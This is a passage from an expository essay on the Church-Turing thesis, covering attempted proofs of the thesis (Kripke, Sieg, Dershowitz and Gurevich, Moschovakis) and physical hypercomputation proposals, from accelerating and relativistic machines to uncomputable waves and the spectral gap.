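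Saul Kripke tried to close this gap in 2013 by arguing that all calculation is a form of deduction. Take the instructions "put 2 in r" and "add 3 to r". That r ends up holding 5 follows logically from the fact that somebody carried out these instructions in this order. Kripke's argument then runs as follows:

1. Every step of a computation follows deductively from the instructions, together with the input and any mathematical premises they rely on.
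2. First-order logic with identity can express the steps of any mathematical argument. Kripke calls this claim "Hilbert's thesis".
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever follows from first-order premises has a proof from them.
4. A Turing machine can generate all such proofs, and so it eventually finds the one that gives the result.

The last two claims are theorems, so a doubter has to attack one of the first two. Copeland objects that the first isn't special to computation, because one can describe the execution of any instructions deductively, even instructions that no one could carry out. We can indeed deduce that r = h(p, x) from the instruction "put h(p, x) in r", where h is the function that solves the halting problem. But Kripke needs a deduction of the actual value, 0 or 1, and no finite list of true first-order premises yields the right value for every p and x. If one did,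 a Turing machine could solve the halting problem by searching for proofs. Kripke's argument therefore excludes such instructions if Hilbert's thesis is true.

The restriction to first-order logic is essential. In second-order logic, "every" can also range over properties, and a finite list of axioms describes the natural numbers completely. For any program, either the statement that it halts or the statement that it doesn't then follows from the axioms, meaning that the statement is true whenever the axioms are. But no Turing machine can list everything that follows in this sense. According to Copeland, Hilbert regarded second-order logic as indispensable, so the name "Hilbert's thesis" is misleading.

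A defender of Kripke can answer that a person who calculates needs an actual proof, not just a result that follows. Boker and Dershowitz report an objection to this answer by the computer scientist Michael Rabin. Somebody who doubts the Church-Turing thesis may also believe in a stronger logic whose proofs people can check mechanically but Turing machines cannot. To exclude such a logic, Kripke has to assume that checking a proof is recursive, much as Church assumed that each step is. Rabin said that he would be equally surprised by a machine stronger than Turing's and by a computation that first-order logic cannot express. Kripke's argument is therefore useful mainly to people who already find Hilbert's thesis more certain than Church's.

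### Turing's restrictions as axioms

Sieg turned the restrictions in Turing's analysis into axioms, which rest on two principles. Boundedness means that the person calculating can immediately recognize only a bounded number of different arrangements of symbols. Locality means that they can change only an arrangement they immediately recognize.

In the formal version, a configuration is a finite set whose members may themselves be finite sets, and so on down to objects without members. There is also a finite list of stereotypes, which are the kinds of part that the calculator can recognize. Sieg's axioms require that

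- each configuration contains exactly one largest part that matches a stereotype;
- a fixed operation determines what replaces this part;
- the next configuration consists of the replacement and everything else in the old configuration, unchanged.

For example, when the machine that adds 1 to a binary number carries past a 1, the operation acts on the scanned square, its left neighbor and a mark that records the machine's state. It replaces the 1 with 0, moves the mark to the left and leaves the rest of the tape unchanged. Sets can represent a sheet of squared paper as well as a tape, so this approach doesn't depend on Turing's brief remark that two dimensions are unnecessary.

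Sieg proved that a Turing machine can compute whatever a calculator of this kind computes. The axioms show which restrictions the proof uses, but these are still Turing's, and Boker and Dershowitz observe that people who doubt Turing's argument tend to doubt Sieg's too. Some critics also object to describing every configuration as a set of sets, since most algorithms do not represent their data this way.

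### Gurevich's postulates

The logician Joseph Shoenfield, like Gödel in the 1930s, thought the thesis might follow from axioms that most people find evidently true. In 1993 he reported that nobody had found such axioms despite "strenuous efforts". In *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) say that they have found them.

Three of their four postulates come from earlier work with a different purpose. In *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms*, Gurevich recalls noticing in the 1980s that different compilers interpreted the same programming language differently. He wanted a machine that could give any program an exact meaning. A Turing machine can simulate every program, but it may need a huge number of steps to simulate one step of the original, and the simulation obscures the idea of the program. He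 therefore looked for a model that could follow every algorithm step for step, using the algorithm's own data and operations.

The configurations of this model are structures, in the sense of mathematical logic. A structure is a set of objects, called its domain, together with named functions on them. The natural numbers with addition and multiplication are one example, and a graph with a function that tells whether two points are joined is another. Names such as "a" and "b" can stand for single objects and change from one configuration to the next, like the variables of a program. The four postulates are as follows:

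1. Sequential time: an algorithm has a set of configurations, some of which are initial, and a partial function that takes each configuration to the next. The algorithm stops where this function has no value.
2. Abstract state: configurations are structures with the same finite list of names. A step never changes the domain. If one replaces the objects of a configuration with others and adjusts the functions to match, the result is also a configuration, and the algorithm treats it in the corresponding way.
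3. Bounded exploration: there is a finite list of critical terms, which are expressions built from the names. If two configurations give all these terms the same values, the algorithm makes the same changes in both.
4. Arithmetical state: at the start, the algorithm has only the input, basic arithmetic on the natural numbers, and logical operations such as "and" and "not". Everything else is blank.

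Euclid's algorithm satisfies all of them. Let a and b be the inputs, let "out" be the place for the result, and let ⊥ mean "blank". The algorithm consists of three commands:

if b ≠ 0 then a := b

if b ≠ 0 then b := a mod b

if b = 0 and out = ⊥ then out := a

All commands whose conditions hold take effect together, using the old values. The remainder a mod b can be computed with only basic arithmetic, since it equals a − b · (a div b). The critical terms are a, b, 0, a mod b, out and ⊥. The computation for 1071 and 462 is as follows.

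| Steps taken | a | b | out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1071 | 462 | ⊥ |
| 1 | 462 | 147 | ⊥ |
| 2 | 147 | 21 | ⊥ |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | ⊥ |
| 4 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

No condition holds after the fourth step, so the algorithm stops.

Gurevich explains bounded exploration, the least obvious of the postulates, with two instructions about graphs. "Mark every point that is joined to a marked point" can change any number of points at once. "Write 'yes' if some point is joined to no other" changes only one value but requires examining the whole graph. Neither instruction satisfies the postulate if the algorithm can only check whether two given points are joined.

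Both instructions are short, so an exact, finite text does not guarantee bounded exploration. Dershowitz and Gurevich answer that such an instruction is itself an operation. Either the algorithm has it from the start, or it needs its own program that goes through the graph point by point. *A more abstract bounded exploration postulate* (2022) gives a different version of the requirement and shows that the two versions are equivalent if the postulates of sequential time and abstract state hold.

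### From the postulates to recursive functions

An abstract state machine is a finite list of commands like the three for Euclid's algorithm. Gurevich proved that every algorithm that satisfies the postulates of sequential time, abstract state and bounded exploration has an abstract state machine with the same configurations and steps.

The proof builds the commands from the critical terms. Every part of a critical term also counts as a critical term. Suppose a step assigns a value v that is not the value of any critical term, and consider a copy of the configuration in which a new object replaces v. The critical terms have the same values in the copy as in the original, so by bounded exploration the step must assign v there too. But v does not exist in the copy, which is a contradiction. Every value that a step assigns is therefore the value of a critical term. The same reasoning applies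 to the places where the step assigns values, so a command of the form f(s) := t, with critical terms s and t, can describe each change.

The last step is to determine when the algorithm makes each change. This depends only on which critical terms have equal values. Suppose two configurations have the same pattern of equalities. One can then replace the objects in one of them so that its critical terms have the same values as in the other, and bounded exploration again forces the same changes. Three terms, for example, allow five patterns, since all three can be equal, all three can be different, or one of the three possible pairs can be equal while the remaining term differs. Any finite list of terms has finitely many patterns, so a finite program can include the right commands for each pattern, with the pattern as their condition.

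Dershowitz and Gurevich then use the arithmetical-state postulate. An ordinary program can simulate the machine by keeping a list of all the values the machine has assigned, which at the start contains only the inputs. Each step evaluates a fixed number of terms, using basic arithmetic and the list, and adds a limited number of entries. If the list is encoded as a number, each step is a recursive function, so the algorithm computes a partial recursive function for the same reason that a Turing machine does. The postulates therefore imply that each step is recursive, which Church had to assume.

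Conversely, these machines compute every partial recursive function, because a few commands can simulate each instruction of a counter machine.

### Which postulate sets the limit?

The postulates of sequential time, abstract state and bounded exploration don't limit algorithms to computable functions. They also hold for algorithms on complex numbers, such as

if |z| ≤ 2 then z := z² + c,

which repeats the step that defines the Mandelbrot set until z is more than 2 away from 0. The domain is the set of complex numbers, and the algorithm starts with exact arithmetic on them and a test for whether |z| ≤ 2. It has only a handful of critical terms, but nobody can write down an arbitrary complex number exactly. Gurevich (2019), in *Unconstrained Church-Turing Thesis Cannot Possibly Be True*, gives two older examples of algorithms that are not effective in this sense: Euclid's method for the lengths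 of line segments, and Gauss's method for solving linear equations with real coefficients.

An algorithm on natural numbers can satisfy these three postulates and still solve the halting problem. If the initial operations include h, a single command is enough:

if out = ⊥ then out := h(p, x).

Bounded exploration limits how many terms the algorithm evaluates in one step, but not how hard it is to evaluate them. For example, the instruction "If this formula is provable, write 1" satisfies bounded exploration if provability is one of the initial operations. In this respect, bounded exploration is much weaker than Turing's bound on the number of squares that a calculator can observe.

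Dershowitz and Gurevich prove that any algorithm satisfying the postulates of sequential time, abstract state and bounded exploration computes a function that is partial recursive relative to its initial operations, treated as oracles. The restriction to recursive functions therefore comes from the arithmetical-state postulate, which excludes h. Reisig, in *The Expressive Power of Abstract-State Machines*, likewise finds that abstract state machines in general go far beyond computable systems.

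Dershowitz and Gurevich informally describe this postulate as allowing only "undeniably computable operations" at the start. The exact choice of operations hardly matters, because zero, the successor function and an equality test are enough to compute every recursive function, and adding other recursive functions does not make any more functions computable.

An algorithm on numbers may also use other objects, such as strings, graphs or matrices. Dershowitz and Gurevich therefore give a broader version of the arithmetical-state postulate. It requires an encoding of all the objects as numbers, under which the initial operations become recursive functions and the map from each natural number to its code is also recursive. The same program can then run on the codes, so the algorithm still computes only partial recursive functions.

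The broader version looks circular, since it uses "recursive" to define which operations are effective. Boker and Dershowitz avoid this in *Three Paths to Effectiveness* by having the algorithm start with constructors, operations that build every object in exactly one way. For numbers, these can be zero and the successor function, and for strings, the empty string and the operations that add a letter. Apart from constructors, the algorithm may start only with finitely many stored values, or with operations that have programs of the same kind. They prove that this version allows exactly the same models of computation as one that requires recursive operations under an encoding.

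### Is this a proof of the thesis?

Copeland objects that the theorem Dershowitz and Gurevich call Church's thesis is not the thesis Church stated, because effective calculability does not appear in the theorem. Deriving the thesis from the theorem requires the further claim that every effective method satisfies the four postulates. This claim is again about an informal notion, and it has no proof. Other critics complain that the argument merely "moves the goalpost".

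Defenders of the proof reply that every proof starts from principles accepted without proof, and that nobody rejects theorems of set theory because the axioms might not fully capture the idea of a set. This is a good answer to Kleene and Folina, since an unproved premise about an informal notion does not make a proof worthless. But a proof is only as convincing as its premises, so the postulates have to be more evident than the thesis.

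Sequential time and abstract state are easy to accept. A person who follows exact instructions takes one step after another, and mathematicians have long described all kinds of objects as structures. Bounded exploration is also plausible, as long as any instruction that requires examining an unlimited amount of data counts as an operation with its own program. The arithmetical-state postulate is harder to justify, because one has to believe that whatever a person can do with numbers without insight breaks down into simple operations such as adding 1 and testing for equality. The best reason to believe this is still Turing's analysis of the human calculator, so the proof does not replace that analysis.

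The proof makes disagreements more precise. As Dershowitz and Gurevich point out, anyone who thinks an effective method can compute a non-recursive function must reject at least one postulate. Bounded exploration requires a list of critical terms fixed in advance, so it conflicts with Gödel's idea of a mind that keeps developing new states, unless fixed rules govern that development. Someone who believes people can simply see whether a program halts would instead reject the arithmetical-state postulate.

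Peter Shor, who found the quantum algorithm for factoring, raised a different objection in an online discussion that Gurevich quotes. The postulates do not cover probabilistic or quantum computation, so Shor considers them false in the real world, although he thinks the thesis is probably true. Gurevich replies that the proof covers only algorithms as they were understood in the 1930s, which proceed in single steps of limited complexity. That is enough for the original thesis, since a person with paper and pencil works this way.

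Gurevich believes that similar proofs are possible for some other kinds of algorithm, including quantum circuits, but that no thesis about all kinds of algorithm could be true. One of his examples is a compiler that programmers keep updating forever. Each use has its own serial number, so the compiler computes a function of the serial number and the program it receives. This function need not be Turing-computable, because it depends on the programmers' future decisions. But those decisions do not follow from any finite list of instructions fixed in advance, so the example does not affect the thesis of 1936.

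### Algorithms as recursive definitions

The logician Yiannis Moschovakis disagrees with Gurevich about what an algorithm is. Consider a finite tree in which every point is either a leaf or has a left and a right branch. To find out whether all the leaves above a point x are red, one can use the following definition:

- If x is a leaf, the answer is "yes" exactly when x is red.
- Otherwise, the answer is "yes" exactly when it is "yes" for both the left and the right branch.

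For Moschovakis, a recursive definition like this one already expresses an algorithm, and a machine that checks the left branch first is one implementation of it. Dershowitz and Gurevich regard the definition as only a partial description, because a program that starts on the left and one that starts on the right go through different configurations and so count as different algorithms.

How a program evaluates a recursive definition can even affect which function it computes, as with lambda terms that discard an argument whose evaluation would never end. Boker and Dershowitz add that the usual definition of a recursive function comes with a rule for calculating it, such as working from the inside out and from left to right. The definition and the rule together determine a sequence of configurations.

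In *On the Church-Turing Thesis and Relative Recursion*, Moschovakis (2014) derives the Church-Turing thesis from two claims of his own. The first, which he calls the Relative Recursion Thesis, is that for any set of objects with any given operations, a function is computable from the operations exactly when it can be defined by a system of recursive definitions that uses only them. The second is that the natural numbers are nothing more than a starting point, 0, and a successor function that satisfy the usual axioms, including induction. If so, a function on the numbers is computable exactly when it is computable from 0, the successor function and equality. By the Relative Recursion Thesis, every computable function on the numbers then has a recursive definition in terms of these, and every function with such a definition is Turing-computable.

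This argument does not mention strings or human eyesight, but it depends on the Relative Recursion Thesis, which Moschovakis says he does not see how to prove. Much like the arithmetical-state postulate, the argument also excludes the halting function h because h is not one of the operations that come with the numbers. The disagreement about algorithms does not affect the result, because recursive definitions and abstract state machines compute exactly the same functions when both start from 0, the successor function and equality.

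## Does the thesis limit what physical machines can compute?

The Church-Turing thesis of 1936 does not limit machines, because it concerns only what a person can work out by an effective method. A machine might do something that no person with paper and pencil can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing Turing or Church wrote shows that either ruled this out. *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) points out that Turing even suggested, in a 1951 radio lecture, that quantum mechanics might prevent a computer from simulating the brain. Later writers have nevertheless used the name "Church-Turing thesis" for claims about all machines or all physical systems.

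### Claims about machines

Robin Gandy was perhaps the first to separate these claims from Turing's. In a 1980 paper he stated what he called Thesis M: "What can be calculated by a machine is computable", meaning computable by a Turing machine. In 1985 the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently made broader claims, which the Encyclopedia combines into the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis. According to this thesis, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. The thesis requires only approximate simulation because physical quantities may vary continuously, and a Turing machine cannot reproduce every real number exactly.

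Copeland and Shagrir (2020), in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish three forms of the physical thesis:

- Modest: every function that a physical system computes is Turing-computable.
- Bold: a Turing machine can simulate the behaviour of every physical system to any desired accuracy.
- Super-bold: a Turing machine can also answer every question about that behaviour.

The super-bold form implies the bold form, which implies the modest form. Thesis M is an example of the modest form, and the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis is an example of the bold form. A universal Turing machine shows how the bold and super-bold forms differ, because another Turing machine can easily simulate it step by step, but no Turing machine can determine for every input whether it will ever halt. The super-bold form is therefore false if a machine with an unlimited tape counts as a physical system.

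The computer scientist Allen Newell argued in 1980 that the agreement between Turing machines, recursive functions and other models showed that they were the most general machines possible. The Encyclopedia calls this the "equivalence fallacy". The models were attempts to define what people can calculate, so their agreement is evidence about human calculation. The equivalence proofs also apply only to models whose steps are recursive functions, so they would not cover a physical process that was not recursive.

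### Gandy's principles

Turing had analyzed what people can compute, and Gandy wanted to do the same for machines. Turing's analysis does not cover machines that change many symbols at once. Gandy considered only deterministic machines that are discrete, which means that they pass from one distinct state to the next. Sieg and Byrnes (1999) note in *An abstract model for parallel computations* that Gandy replaced the limits of human memory with physical ones. He assumed that a machine's parts cannot be smaller than a certain size and that no signal travels faster than light.

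Together these assumptions limit how many parts can affect any one part in a single step. Suppose that a step takes a nanosecond and every part fills at least a cubic centimetre. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so only parts within that distance can affect the part in question. A sphere with a radius of 30 centimetres has room for about 113,000 parts.

Gandy expressed his requirements as four principles:

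1. A fixed operation takes each state of the machine to the next.
2. States can consist of parts that themselves have parts, but there is a limit to how deep this nesting goes.
3. Every state can be put together, in only one way, from basic parts of a limited number of kinds.
4. What happens to each part in a step depends only on a bounded neighbourhood of that part. Gandy called this "local causation" and considered it the most important principle.

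He proved that a machine that obeys all four computes only Turing-computable functions. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak illustrate the principles with the Game of Life, which John Conway invented in 1970. Each cell in its grid of squares is either on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. All cells change together. The grid can be as large as one likes, but the next state of a cell depends on only nine cells, which have 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. A Turing machine can therefore store the rules in a finite table and work out the new grid cell by cell, keeping the old grid until it has finished.

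Gandy's proof also covers harder cases, such as machines whose parts all print on the same stretch of tape. *A Category Theoretic Interpretation of Gandy's Principles for Mechanisms* (Razavi and Schalk, 2019) proves a similar result without fixing in advance what the states are made of.

The theorem needs all four principles. Without local causation, for example, a single step could replace a row of n strokes with f(n) strokes for any function f. Gandy noted that weakening almost any of the principles makes every function calculable, and he seems to have regarded this as absurd. Copeland and Shagrir disagree in *Physical Computation*, since every function is computable relative to some set of operations. They are right that Gandy's remark does not show that nature obeys the principles. Gandy himself admitted that machines in Newtonian physics need not obey them. Newtonian rods can be rigid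 and of any length, and messengers can travel at any speed, so a part can respond in one step to something arbitrarily far away.

### An accelerating Turing machine

A machine with unlimited speed could complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. For example, a Turing machine could take one unit of time for its first step and then half as long for each step as for the one before.

| Step | Time for this step | Total time |
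|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1 7/8 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ | 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ |

The total never reaches 2, so after 2 units the machine has taken every step its program requires, even if there are infinitely many. To find out whether a program halts, the machine writes 0 on a reserved square, then simulates the program. If the program halts, the machine goes back and replaces the 0 with 1. After 2 units, the square therefore holds 1 if the program halts and 0 if it runs forever.

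The accelerating machine's elementary operations are still reading, writing and moving one square. Its extra power comes from giving a result after infinitely many steps, whereas an effective method must finish after finitely many, so it is not a counterexample to the thesis of 1936. Building one would refute Thesis M, but the machine would soon have to move faster than light. If the squares are a centimetre wide and the first step takes a second, this happens in the 36th step.

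In 2001 Brian Davies described a version with a limit on speed, set in a Newtonian universe where matter can be divided without end. Each machine in a series carries out one step of the simulation. If the program has halted, the machine sends a signal to the first machine. Otherwise it builds a smaller and faster copy of itself to carry out the next step. The whole series takes a finite time and fits into a finite space. In our universe the series would end quickly, because a machine one centimetre across becomes smaller than an atom after 27 halvings.

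### Chance and irregular clocks

Gandy's theorem does not cover machines that act at random. Church pointed out in 1940 that no Turing machine can compute a random sequence of digits, so a device that tossed a coin forever would produce something uncomputable. But the coin would not help anyone compute a chosen function that a Turing machine can't. If a machine with a coin gives the right value of f(n) with probability greater than one half for every n, a Turing machine can also compute f. It goes through all possible series of tosses, adding up the probability of each answer until one answer, which must be f(n), passes one half.

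Copeland and Shagrir also imagine two ordinary machines that print on a shared tape, one only 1s and the other only 0s. The order of the digits depends on when each machine prints. If this timing follows no computable rule, the digits could encode which programs halt, although each machine does nothing unusual. The example is consistent, but the timing is itself an oracle, and the example gives no reason to think that our universe contains machines timed this way.

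### Relativistic computers

Einstein's general theory of relativity suggests a way for a machine to take infinitely many steps without speeding up or shrinking any of its parts. Two clocks that separate and meet again can show different elapsed times. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, one path lasts forever by its own clock, but a traveller on another path reaches, after a finite time, a point whose past contains the entire first path. Itamar Pitowsky described a computer based on this idea in a 1987 lecture.

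István Németi and colleagues in Budapest proposed a version with a large, slowly rotating black hole. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?*, consider it the most physically realistic version so far. An ordinary computer stays outside the black hole and simulates a program, sending a signal if the program halts. An observer falls in. The black hole has an outer and an inner horizon, and by the time the observer reaches the inner one, the computer's endless future lies entirely in the observer's past. If no signal has arrived by then, the program never halts. Németi and colleagues argue that the observer could survive and use the answer.

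Only the answer "never halts" requires infinite time, because the observer can conclude nothing from the lack of a signal until the computer's entire future has passed. Even an observer who survived could not return through the outer horizon to tell anyone left behind.

This arrangement respects both of Gandy's physical assumptions. Copeland and Shagrir argue that it escapes his theorem because it violates his principle that a fixed operation takes each state to the next. When the observer concludes that the program never halts, this conclusion cannot follow from a last state of the computer, because every state has a later one. The starting state still determines the result, as a limit of all the states in which no signal was sent. Copeland and Shagrir therefore call such a machine deterministic in the ordinary sense but not "Gandy-deterministic". The same is true of the accelerating machine.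 Its reserved square has a definite content after 2 units only because the machine changes it at most once. If the machine switched the square between 0 and 1 forever, its rules would not determine what the square holds at the end.

### What quantum physics allows

General relativity leaves out quantum effects. In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Borsten and Kim (2026) argue that these effects prevent an infinite gain of time in the known proposals. They measure the gain by the time advantage α, the time that passes for the computer divided by the time that passes for the observer.

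Some gain is possible even without gravity. Suppose that an observer accelerates in a straight line for ten years by their own clock, at the rate at which objects fall on Earth, while the computer coasts to the meeting point. The computer then has about 169 years to work. Faster acceleration gives a larger gain, but by the Unruh effect of quantum field theory an accelerating observer is exposed to heat radiation, with a temperature proportional to the acceleration. For an observer who can survive temperatures up to T, Borsten and Kim derive the limit

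ln α ≤ πTτ,

where τ is the observer's elapsed time, in units that make the speed of light and the basic constants of quantum and heat theory equal to 1. This is a generous limit. At room temperature it lets ln α grow by about 10¹⁴ every second, although to get close to that an observer would have to accelerate nearly 10²² times as fast as a falling object on Earth. But α stays finite, and a finite gain makes no new functions computable. It only means that the computer completes more steps, still finitely many, before the observer reads the result.

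Heat also spoils the proposals in which the computer has infinite time. Black holes evaporate by giving off radiation, so one would last forever only if it were surrounded by radiation of the same temperature. The computer would have to run in that radiation. Very energetic particles are very rare there, but over an infinite time the computer is practically certain to be hit by one that destroys it. If it can survive collisions up to an energy E, it lasts for a time of roughly e to the power E/T, where T is the temperature of the radiation in units of energy. The same happens in anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime that would otherwise give the computer infinite time.

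According to a proposed principle of quantum gravity, nothing can cross the inner horizon, and an observer who tries burns up. This contradicts the hope of Németi and colleagues that the observer could emerge unharmed with the answer.

Borsten and Kim make a strong case that relativistic computers are impossible, but they don't prove it. Their argument about heat rests on well-understood physics, but other parts of the case, such as the claims that every black hole can evaporate and that nobody can cross the inner horizon, rest on conjectures about quantum gravity. They also leave out an observer who consists purely of information and travels as a signal at the speed of light.

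Memory is a further obstacle. A computer with N possible states must repeat one within N steps and then loop forever, so infinite time doesn't help without unlimited memory. Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit in 1981 under which a device one metre across with a mass of one kilogram can store at most about 10⁴³ bits. A computer that simulates arbitrary programs would therefore have to keep growing. The same limit is evidence against a physical constant whose digits encode the answers to the halting problem, because an object of finite size and energy could not store infinitely many digits.

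### Reaching equilibrium as an elementary operation

Other proposals concern possible uncomputable behaviour in ordinary matter. In *What is Church's Thesis?* (written in 1982, published in 2002), Doyle suggests adding an elementary operation to Turing's list, in which a physical system settles into one of a set of separate equilibrium states. Many physical systems, such as molecules, do this. Doyle argues that it happens so "easily, reproducibly, and mindlessly" that it deserves the same status as marking a piece of paper.

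He suspects that Turing's operations together with this one would compute functions that are not recursive. His example uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no Turing machine can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Doyle imagines computing, for each equation, the structure of a molecule that has an energy level in a certain range if and only if the equation has a solution. A chemist could then make the molecule and test whether it reaches that level.

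If such molecules existed, they would provide a usable machine, not just an unanswerable question about nature. But Doyle offers the idea as a suspicion, describes no actual molecule, and concedes that engineering limits may prevent anyone from handling molecules of arbitrary size. It is also hard to see how a molecule could do the computation. The equation x² − 61y² = 1 looks simple, but its smallest solution in positive integers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. For Diophantine equations in general, no computable function of the equation bounds the size of its smallest solution. The molecule's energy levels would have to reflect numbers of every size, and a chemist who saw no equilibrium would not know how much longer to wait.

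Gandy made a general argument of this kind in an unpublished manuscript of 1993, which Copeland and Shagrir quote. Suppose someone designs a continuous device to determine which of the first J programs halt. Let β be the number of steps taken by the longest-running program that halts. If the designer knows a number B that is at least β, the device is unnecessary, because an ordinary computer can run each program for B steps and check which have halted. If the designer knows no such number, Gandy claimed, the device will give some wrong answers. He presented this as a challenge and did not think it could be proved without a narrower definition of such devices. Tien Kieu, who proposed a quantum device for the purpose, replied that his device would supply B as an output and could make the probability of error as small as one likes. Amit Hagar and Alex Korolev have criticised Kieu's proposal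 in detail, and Copeland and Shagrir consider the general question open.

### A wave with uncomputable values

Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981 that the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions can turn a computable starting state into an uncomputable later one. A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose that a wave starts at rest and is the same in every direction, so that its height depends only on the distance r from the centre. Call this height f(r). If waves travel one unit of distance per unit of time, the height at the centre at time t is

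f(t) + t · f′(t),

where f′(t) is the slope of f at distance t. The later height thus depends on the slope of the starting wave as well as its height.

A function can be computable although its slope is not. To construct such a function f, we choose a separate distance rₚ for each program p. If p halts after m steps, we give f a ripple, at most 2⁻ᵐ high, that passes through 0 at rₚ with slope 2⁻ᵖ. If p never halts, we leave f flat there. As in Rice's proof about equality, a machine can approximate f to within 2⁻ᵏ by running p for k steps. But the slope at rₚ is 2⁻ᵖ if p halts and 0 if it does not, so no machine can compute all the slopes. The slope at rₚ determines the wave's height at the centre at time rₚ, which is above 0 exactly if p halts.

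Nobody could use this idealised wave to solve the halting problem. To create the ripple for a program that halts after 1,000 steps, one would first have to run the program to know that the ripple belongs there, and then shape the wave to within 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of a unit, far below the size of an atom. According to the Encyclopedia, whether any such starting state can occur in nature is still open.

The result also depends on what information about the starting wave the machine receives. According to nLab's *computable physics*, Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong argued in 2002 that a different notion of computability suits physics better, and that wave propagation is computable under it. If a machine receives approximations to the starting wave's slopes as well as its heights, it can compute the later heights. On this view, the uncomputable information was already in the starting slopes, and the wave's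 motion only transferred it to the heights.

### The spectral gap

In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that a well-known problem in quantum physics is undecidable. The problem is to determine whether a quantum system is gapped or gapless from a finite description of how neighbouring particles interact. A system is gapped if its next possible energy lies a definite distance above its lowest, and gapless if the energies above the lowest form a continuous range. The difference affects many properties of a material.

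Cubitt and colleagues showed how to translate any program into interactions between particles on a flat grid, so that whether the system has a spectral gap depends on whether the program halts. A general method for determining whether such a system has a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

The theorem does not provide a machine that solves the halting problem, because it is about infinite grids and a laboratory sample is finite. Given enough time, a Turing machine can calculate the energies of any finite sample of such a system to any accuracy. But it cannot in general predict from smaller samples what larger ones will be like. A system may look gapless up to some enormous size and then become gapped, and no program can always compute the size at which this happens. The theorem counts against the super-bold thesis but not against the bold one. Cubitt and colleagues acknowledged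 that their systems were artificial. Later work extended the result to particles in a line, but whether it holds for realistic materials is unknown.

Other questions about an unlimited future have the same form. Jens Eisert, Markus Müller and Christian Gogolin proved in 2012 that no algorithm can always determine whether repeating certain quantum measurements makes some sequence of results impossible. Each experiment is still finite, and performing it does not answer an undecidable question.

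### Does the device have to be usable?

The proposals threaten different forms of the physical thesis, as the following table shows.

| Proposal | Forms it would refute if physically possible | What it would give a person |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating or relativistic machine | modest, bold and super-bold | answers to halting questions |
| Equilibrium as a single step | modest, bold and super-bold | answers about equations |
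| Uncomputable wave | bold and super-bold | no usable answers |
| Spectral gap | super-bold | no usable answers |

Copeland and Shagrir treat the truth of all three forms as an open empirical question. They know of no evidence that any of them is false in the actual universe, but think it premature to call them true. Whether the modest form holds also depends on what counts as computing. They find it natural to say a relativistic machine computes, because it consists of two ordinary computers that exchange signals. It is less natural to say this of a wave, which only spreads.

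Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, sets a stricter standard for what counts as physical computation. He argues that the bold form is irrelevant to the concerns behind the original thesis, which was about finding the values of functions. A physical process should count as computing a function only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the values they want. The observer must be able to set up the input, read the output and rely on the result. Neither the uncomputable wave nor a random device meets this standard, because nobody can prepare the wave or choose which function the random device computes. Piccinini concludes that no proposed counterexample has been shown to meet the standard, which makes the modest thesis plausible.

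This standard is the right one for comparing machines with Turing's human calculator, who also starts from a given input and ends with a readable answer. It also rules out trivial counterexamples. *A Hypercomputational Alien* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2005) describes a visitor from space who uses an encoding that gives even numerals to the programs that halt. If that encoding were allowed, an ordinary machine could refute the thesis by checking whether a program's numeral is even.

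But usability alone can't answer the question, because what a finite observer can do depends on the laws of physics. If equilibrating molecules worked as Doyle hopes, people could use them as easily as they use a thermometer. It would be circular to reject them by assuming that finite observers can carry out only Turing-computable processes.

Even if someone built a device that solved the halting problem, it would be hard to verify that it did. Running a program can confirm that it halts, but not that it never halts. A thousand correct answers would prove little, since an ordinary machine could give the same answers from a stored table. To trust the device, people would need a well-tested physical theory that explained why it worked and that held at whatever precision or length of time the device required.

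Dresner (2008) asks why counterexamples to Thesis M are so hard to find if it is a separate claim that could easily have been false. Gandy's theorem gives part of the answer. A machine made of a limited number of kinds of parts, each affected only by its surroundings, works by steps that a finite table can describe, just as Turing's calculator does. A machine not covered by the theorem has to complete infinitely many steps, use unlimited precision or contain a process that is uncomputable from the start, and no experiment has yet found a way to do any of these.
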